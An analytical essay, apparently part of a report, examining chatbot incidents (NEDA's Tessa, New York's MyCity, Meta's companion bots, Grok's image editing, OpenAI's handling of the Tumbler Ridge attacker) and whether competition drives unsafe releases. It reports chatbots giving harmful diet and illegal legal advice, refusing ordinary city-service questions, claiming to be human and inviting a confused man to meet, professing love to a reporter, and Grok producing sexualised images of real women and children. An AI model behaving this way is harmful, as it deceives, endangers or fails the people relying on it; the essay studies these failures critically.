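The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, decided to close a helpline it had run for more than 20 years. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" towards AI-assisted technology and a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's staff had recently voted to unionise, according to Cheddar News. Tessa had already been available since February 2022, and Entrepreneur reports that Thompson and one of the chatbot's designers both described it as a supplement to human contact.

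That May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot, Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell had raised the subject herself, and Arnold's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* quotes her asking whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder. Many health websites would answer similarly, and Maxwell accepted that the advice might sound benign to most people. But Tessa was giving it on behalf of an eating disorders charity, to people whose illness can be made worse by a calorie target.

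Tessa's designers had tried to make such an answer impossible. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it with NEDA's funding. The team thought AI was not ready for these users, so their version followed rules and could reply only with text they had written in advance. It delivered a course meant to prevent eating disorders, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Because the team studied this version, their research could not show how Tessa would answer an open question in words no clinician had checked, or whether it could do the work of a helpline.

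Cass, the company that operated Tessa, changed how the chatbot worked in 2022. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told Michigan Public's reporter that a "systems upgrade" had added a question-and-answer feature, which used generative AI to write new replies. He said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved. The contract might settle whether Cass was entitled to make the change, but even a clause allowing upgrades would not show that anyone at NEDA understood what this one did.

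NEDA had some warning. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said those lines came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. Rauws also said that NEDA reported a second unsuitable answer in early 2023, from the generative feature, but Thompson said she did not know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had already seen Tessa produce a reply that was not in the script.

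An essay from Stanford Law School, *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom*, argues that Tessa "was not malfunctioning". This is true of Cass's software, which composed answers as Cass had designed it to, but those answers were plainly a fault by NEDA's standards. The two organisations had different ideas of what Tessa was built to do, and apparently no procedure required them to compare those ideas before the change went live. An ordinary precaution would have been to require NEDA's approval, then new testing, for any change to how Tessa answered. NEDA could also have kept the helpline open and continued to use Tessa as a supplement.

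NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Thompson later said that people had conflated separate decisions about the helpline and the chatbot, though her own email had presented them together. It is not clear that the advice hurt anyone. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, as was a psychologist who got similar replies, and Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of Tessa's roughly 2,500 users had received such advice.

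### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it basic questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in the city, though the voucher rule has rare exceptions.

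These were model failures, since nobody in the city government wanted the chatbot to give such answers. The city's name made them more dangerous. The chatbot was on the city's website, where a shopkeeper who doubted a general chatbot's account of the law would probably go to check it.

Officials knew the risks. At a panel that month, before the investigation appeared, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, alluded to a lawsuit over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He also said the city could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". A contractor on the same panel praised Kim's team for always asking "How do we get to yes?" and for not letting concerns slow the project down.

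After the investigation, Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online while staff worked on it, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot*. Adams said that it needed real-world use to improve, and his chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service. Their argument has some merit, because testers can't think of every question the public will ask. But a driver soon notices bad directions, while an employer who wrongly keeps his waiters' tips may not find out until one of them complains.

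The city's main safeguard was a more prominent disclaimer telling people not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. The chatbot contradicted it, answering yes when The Markup asked whether the bot could be used for professional business advice. The disclaimer also left the product with little purpose, since people were asking it what the law required of their businesses. If they had to check every answer against the city's own pages, a search tool that returned those pages would have served them better. The city could have offered one, or suspended the chatbot until it passed a test on common legal questions.

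Instead, the city expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover its general information service, 311. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still unreliable, though by then its errors were mostly refusals to answer questions it should have answered. It refused a question about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". When asked about business rubbish collection, it said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors repeated the question word for word. The auditors worried that this would most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

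The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors countered that 71% of the feedback was negative. Both feedback figures can come from the same complaints. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, giving 50 a thumbs down. Those 50 are 71% of the rated answers and about 2.3% of 2,200 questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because most people gave no rating, and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

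The accuracy figure had a similar problem because the office had left some of the questions people asked out of its calculation. When the auditors put them back, accuracy for August ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Even at 95% accuracy, a service that takes 2,200 questions would give about 110 unsatisfactory answers. The office said that it already tested the chatbot adversarially, but its evidence was a one-page summary from 2023. It had no plans to move the chatbot out of its "beta" test phase.

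In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving in a city with a $12 billion budget gap. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of Mamdani's transition team had learned of it from the earlier investigation. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended", about 22 months after journalists first showed that it was advising people to break the law. A city law required an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which might catch the next such failure, by June, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

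### Meta's written rules

Meta's 200-page standards had no rule against a chatbot claiming to be human, as the case of Thongbue Wongbandue showed. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the standards also explicitly allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", and gave examples of permitted replies in romantic role-play with a minor. Meta offered these chatbots to anyone aged 13 or over.

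A rule like this affects a chatbot through the people who train it. A Meta contractor who followed the standards would have had no grounds to mark a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as a violation, so the model would have had less chance to learn to avoid such replies.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. But Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* says that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. The standards also barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently thought about where to set the limit. Stone's explanation would also mean that Meta had two contradictory policies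 and gave its trainers the wrong one.

The document shows that Meta could write narrow rules when it saw a need. If a user asked for an image of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the document suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. It also noted that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" output, and a list of tolerable outputs is weak evidence of how often chatbots produce them. However, the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers.

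Two people told Horwitz that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. Such criticism would have made staff less inclined to argue for any restrictions, though it does not show that he asked for or knew of the rule on children.

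A better rule on children would not have helped Wongbandue, who was 76. The transcript shows that he told "Big sis Billie" he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he never asked for a romance. When the chatbot wrote that it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested they meet first. His family did far more to protect him than the product did. His wife hid his phone and tried to distract him with errands, his daughter argued with him, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. None of them knew whom he was going to see until they opened Messenger the day after his fall, so until then only Meta's system had the information both that he was confused and that the woman did not exist.

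Meta could have forbidden its chatbots to claim to be real people or to propose meetings in person. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, now works for a non-profit whose guidelines for children's chatbots caution against bots that pretend to be real people. Adults who enjoy romantic role-play would have lost very little from such rules, since most of them don't need the character to claim that it has a real home.

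Meta deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and Senator Markey's office criticised it for waiting until then. When Horwitz's investigation appeared, Meta had not changed the provisions that applied to Wongbandue, which let chatbots give false information and conduct romances with adults. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the standards and said that senators intended to learn who had approved them. Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, as The Decoder reported.

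### Grok's image editing on X

Grok's posts had already embarrassed xAI before its images caused a larger scandal. According to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting* (2026), Grok's image feature launched in December 2024, at first only for X's top tier of subscribers, and people were reporting sexualised deepfakes by mid-2025. In late December 2025, users began flooding Grok's public account with requests to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok complied and posted the results on X.

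Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated for the New York Times how many were sexualised, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a separate estimate.

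| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in 9 days | Just over 3 million in 11 days |

The estimates differ partly because the CCDH counted more kinds of people and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. A picture doesn't show whether the person consented, so both totals may include some images that people made of themselves, as Musk did.

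The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, so the same proportion would make about 23,000. Because this estimate rests on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000, which would still be appalling, to about 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the CCDH's definition is not a legal one.

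Software for making fake sexual images of real people existed long before Grok. One of the largest forums for them hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, but people had to seek it out. On X, anyone could type a request under a woman's photograph, and Grok would post the altered version where she and her followers might see it. Much of the harm came from putting the feature inside a social network, and it would have been smaller if Grok had sent each picture privately to the person who asked for it.

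When X restricted image creation on 8 January to people who paid for certain features, the number of images dropped sharply. The drop suggests that X could do a lot about the problem without retraining the model, although some of it may have come from fading interest. About a week later, the company said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". X could have taken both measures on 31 December. In the meantime, Grok had posted almost half a million images a day, and on 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the pictures.

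X had not prepared for this. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports it had produced under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the dangers of their services. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

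Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Samad Badech, a computer scientist interviewed by Dawn, suspected that the company had loosened them on purpose and rejected its talk of a "safeguard lapse". Neither has shown what xAI's managers intended. Dawn's quotations about the lapse come from an interview with Grok itself, and Grok's answers are not evidence of what happened inside the company. But intentions matter less after the first few days, because by then anyone at X could see what Grok was posting.

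Despite the restrictions, Grok kept producing pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and users of its separate app and website could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

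Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal inquiry a week later. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law. It also narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, because X had tightened its age checks on pornography. The European Commission's investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, although Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of the old ones.

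### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in a shooting on 10 February 2026 in the remote British Columbia town of Tumbler Ridge, and then took her own life. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

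OpenAI has not said publicly what ChatGPT wrote to her, so it's unclear whether its replies did any harm. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, says her messages described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. The detection software therefore worked, and what followed depended on the company's threshold for referring an account to the police, which at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

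Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm and was relying on press reports. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral.

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for police referrals. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and many of those who write about violence are working on a novel or venting. If they expected the company to pass their messages to the police, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, including people whom a calm reply might have helped. OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

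There would also be many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning an attack, and that software flagged 90 of them along with one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 80,000 harmless people, or almost 900 for each attacker it flagged. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless people and reported 80 of the attackers, the police would still visit ten harmless users for every attacker. These numbers are invented, but any search for something so rare has this problem.

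The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI's reviewers were judging an account that software had flagged, staff had read and the company considered bad enough to ban, rather than choosing from 800 million people. Whether they should call the police depends on how often people with such accounts turn out to be dangerous. If it is one in ten, a discreet call seems well worth the intrusion, but if it is one in 10,000, it probably isn't. OpenAI is much better placed than its critics to estimate this rate.

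The ban was also a poor substitute for a referral. It enforced OpenAI's terms of service, but it did not protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge or keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after the police had released her name. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (Vancouver Sun, 2026) reports that the RCMP, the force investigating the attack, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the shooting.

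OpenAI lowered its threshold for referring accounts some time after the ban. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that the new criteria allow for the possibility that a user might pose an imminent risk without ever discussing a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT (O'Leary, 2026). The company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, before the attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the June account under the new rules.

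OpenAI could have adopted these measures earlier. They would have addressed some of its concerns about sending police to a teenager's home, because a specialist can judge whether a visit is likely to help. Nobody knows whether calling the police in June would have prevented the attack eight months later, since they might have found nothing they could act on.

### Shared features and the problem of hindsight

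Each of these organisations eventually took a step that did not require a better model and had been available all along. NEDA and New York switched off their chatbots, Meta deleted some paragraphs, X limited who could make pictures and OpenAI rewrote its criteria for calling the police. Better models would also have helped in some cases, most obviously New York's.

The organisations were also slow to act on what some of their own people knew or could easily have found out. Complaints about Tessa reached NEDA months before Maxwell's, and reviewers at OpenAI had read the attacker's messages. Most acted only after someone outside prompted them. NEDA acted after receiving a user's screenshots, Meta after questions from Reuters, X after a global outcry, and New York's new mayor after hearing about the chatbot from an aide who had read the press reports. OpenAI is a partial exception because it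 had begun revising its criteria before the attack, but it promised a direct police contact only when Canadian ministers asked for one.

These cases are famous because they went wrong. Hindsight makes the warnings in them seem clearer than they were, and we easily forget the complaints and flagged accounts that led to nothing. A fair test is to ask what each organisation knew when it made its decision, and some of the five cases meet that test better than others.

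New York's case is the least vulnerable to the hindsight objection, because the city kept its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists had published its errors. Judging X's response once the pictures were all over its site, or Meta's written rule on children, doesn't require hindsight either. NEDA's case is less clear, since the October 2022 complaint may have concerned scripted text, and the people who later blamed each other disagree about what they knew. OpenAI's decision is the hardest to condemn. Its reviewers had to predict what one person would do, using evidence that the public has not seen, and the company knew what had happened next when it said it would now refer the account.

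The five cases show how an organisation's decisions can turn a chatbot's output into harm, but they cannot show how often this happens. Other charities may have replaced staff with chatbots without incident, and other cities may run chatbots that get the law right, but reporters would have had little reason to write about them. To judge how often OpenAI's threshold failed, we would need to know how many of the other people whose accounts it banned for violent content in 2025 went on to hurt anyone.

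## Whether firms race to release and underinvest in preventing harm

Critics often blame decisions like these on competition. They argue that competition speeds up the release of new capabilities, that companies therefore spend too little on preventing harm, and that this haste or underspending has hurt people in particular incidents. There is good evidence that companies feel competitive pressure. Evidence on spending is thin because they publish so little about it, and haste plausibly explains only a few of the best-known incidents.

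### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It shows how competition can lead sensible people to take risks, though it was not written about consumer chatbots.

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
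- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team gains speed by giving up safety.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

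Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/*n* on average. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

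*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
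|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in most situations so does having more teams. The risk falls when skill matters more to the result (a higher μ), because a team then gains relatively little by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is. When every team knows every capability, the leader can take precautions and still win only if it is well ahead, so a close race is especially dangerous.

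The model fits chatbots only loosely. In the model, a disaster hurts the winning team as much as anyone else. The harm from a chatbot falls mostly on users, so a company has less reason to be careful than the teams do. On the other hand, the model has a single race with one winner, while chatbot companies release new versions every few months, so a company that loses one round can catch up in the next.

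### A game between two firms

A simpler game describes the commercial problem better. Two firms, A and B, are each about to release a chatbot, and each can test it properly or rush. If both test, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it earns 4 by reaching customers early, and the other earns 1. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each earns 2. The table gives firm A's earnings first.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
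|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firm A earns more by rushing whatever firm B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B tests and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. The same is true for firm B, so both rush and earn 2, although both would have preferred to test and earn 3. Neither firm has to be reckless or mistaken for this to happen.

Now suppose a firm that rushes can expect to pay *L* in compensation to people it harms. Rushing earns 4 − *L* against a firm that tests and 2 − *L* against one that rushes. If *L* is more than 1, testing is better in both cases, so both firms test. But *L* is an average, so if only one rushed release in five leads to a payment, that payment has to be more than 5 for both firms to test. The cost must also depend on rushing, because charging careful and careless firms the same amount would not change their choice.

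The result depends on the invented numbers. If customers avoided unreliable products, a firm that rushed alone might earn only 2.5. Each firm would then want to test if it expected the other to test, and they could agree to do so without any penalty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

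In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a longer game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game to study how language models play it, an unsafe choice earned 1.4 more than a safe one in every round, whatever the rival did. But unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

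People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction. Further analysis showed that players tended to copy their rivals. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of these models, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title implies.

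Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. Someone developing alone might have chosen the unsafe option just as often for the extra money. But the copying suggests that one company's hasty chatbot release could encourage others to rush theirs.

### Evidence that competition speeds up releases

In February 2023 Microsoft let a group of testers use a chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, in its search engine Bing. An NPR report carried by GBH describes some long conversations in which the chatbot called an Associated Press reporter short and ugly and compared him to Hitler. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. When Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then declared its love again.

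Microsoft wanted to be the first big technology company to announce such a chatbot, and critics thought the rush left it little time to study long conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had not expected people to talk to it for hours about personal matters. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged that a company that tries to anticipate everything may be "undercut by the competition", but he still thought the release was irresponsible.

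Mehdi replied that these were a handful of cases among a million testers, and that a company can find only some problems in a laboratory. A careful company would limit its first release, but a million people is a lot for a first trial, and a few employees could have found this problem by chatting to Bing for an evening. Microsoft quickly capped the number of consecutive questions on a topic, a limit it could have imposed from the start and relaxed later.

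Other companies were hurrying too. Around the same time, Meta set up a group to work on generative AI, and Snap said it would soon introduce the chatbot that became My AI, which used OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI showed several signs of haste in early 2025. Georgetown Law notes that the company launched its Deep Research tool on 2 February and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, before publishing safety reports on either. Late reports do not prove that the testing was late or poor. The Financial Times provided more direct evidence on 10 April, when it reported cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, though OpenAI could have made such cuts to save money as well as to beat a rival.

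The motive is clearer in the "Code Orange" of October 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

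A company can pursue such a goal harmlessly, for example by making its chatbot faster. But Turley presented a safer product's lack of appeal as a competitive problem, which is the conflict critics worry about. It is unclear whether the pressure made ChatGPT more dangerous. When Moore, Mock and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.4, the later model endorsed delusions far less often.

By 2026 companies' written safety policies reflected competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make their precautions depend on what competitors do, which follows the logic of the two-firm game. One of the institute's reviewers observed that OpenAI's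 framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions.

The institute also asked companies how long outside testers had continuous access to their latest models before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", where the next option was more than three. That may be long enough to test prepared prompts, but it is short for studying how a relationship with a chatbot develops. Outside testers are also in short supply. OpenAI said that METR, an independent evaluator, chose not to assess GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

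Companies sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system in 2026 because it was good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and did not release Fable 5, a model with more safeguards, to the public until June. The company evidently accepted some delay in a very competitive market. But its concern was hacking, so this is weak evidence about whether a company would delay a chatbot that was bad for lonely people.

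### What companies spend on preventing harm

AI companies almost certainly spend less on preventing harm than on making their models more capable, but this is weak evidence that they underinvest in prevention. A carmaker also spends less on brakes than on the rest of the car. To show underinvestment, a critic would need evidence that more spending on prevention would have avoided more harm than it cost. Some spending, such as on training a model to be more accurate, also serves both purposes.

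Companies publish very little that would help settle this question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a transparency index to track how much AI companies disclose. Their average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclosed about computing resources and the effects of models after release.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, saying that more than ten people worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round its safeguards. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people were in them. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Vergnolle cites internal documents that also indicate Grok's safety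 team was tiny.

No company has published a comparable figure for computing power either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses 5% for safety and 50% for research on new capabilities, but these are assumptions in an economic model, not estimates of what any company does.

Staff departures are better documented. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. One of the team's two departing leaders wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Georgetown Law, nearly half of the OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence reportedly left in the following months. People who quit in protest are not neutral witnesses, but OpenAI must at least have lost a lot of expertise when so many left.

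Those departures did not necessarily make ChatGPT more dangerous to its users. Catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, require different tests and experts from flattery or emotional dependence. A company can spend heavily on one kind of risk while neglecting the other. When asked about outside testing of GPT-5.5, for instance, OpenAI described work on biology, hacking and deception. The question was about the dangers that companies had prioritised in their safety frameworks, so the answer mainly shows what those frameworks cover. One reviewer for the institute called the industry's focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

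Other signs also suggest that OpenAI gave everyday harms lower priority. On 15 April 2025, ten days before it released the flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that its main safety framework required it to assess before a release. That spring, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the investigators were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The New York Times later uncovered nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine in which people were hospitalised and three in which people died.

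The published documents of other companies suggest a similar gap. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that their technical reports contained little about how the companies protected individual users. xAI's documents concentrated on severe, large-scale harm, though OpenAI's did discuss emotional dependence and symptoms of mental illness. None of the four named anyone on its website as accountable for responsible AI. The companies may do more to protect users than their documents describe.

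OpenAI has since set up a $2 million programme of research grants on AI and mental health. It received more than 1,000 applications, so an equal split would have given each applicant less than $2,000. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has promised at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. That money is for much more than harm to users, so the two amounts are not directly comparable, but OpenAI can plainly afford a larger research programme on mental health.

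The foundation's control may matter less than it seems. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. The critics accept that having two directors who serve only on the foundation's board meets the minimum in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. But they argue that the other nine have a conflict of interest, because they are responsible for both a charitable mission and a company under pressure to make money for investors.

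### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six categories. The table shows each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and its grades in two of the categories.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
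|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful AI, and the other two failed both. This may not mean that companies look after their users better than they prepare for catastrophe, because the grades for current harms depend heavily on how models perform on standard sets of prompts. The institute acknowledges that these tests miss self-harm, wrongful deaths and psychosis associated with AI, and says benchmark results are only a minimum. The reviewers also considered documented incidents, including the Raine case and Grok's images.

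The experts relied mostly on public information, so they could not easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey have the four lowest scores. They may well be the least safe, but the experts also had less information about them, and answering the survey was one of the indicators.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, since the businesses using those models can add their own safeguards. This objection is fair for a model sold to a bank with its own engineers, but less convincing for a chatbot that the developer offers directly to the public.

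In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced a narrower rating in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, even when someone uses common tricks to get past a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. It rates models rather than companies, so it could help a business choose a model, but it does not measure whether the developer rushed or how many people the developer employs to prevent harm.

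### Evidence that companies do invest in safety

OpenAI's record since August 2025 is the best evidence against the idea that companies simply neglect their users. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, whereas GPT-4o had tended to recommend a crisis line. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directed the Stanford work, praised these replies but said the chatbot still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

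OpenAI has worked on that weakness too. By mid-2026 its standard pre-launch tests included simulated users that adapt their messages to the model's replies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these tests covered mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and could find problems that appear only in long exchanges. The company had also begun searching conversations for discussion of suicide and alerting parents whose children indicated plans to harm themselves, and in late 2025 it was preparing to verify users' ages.

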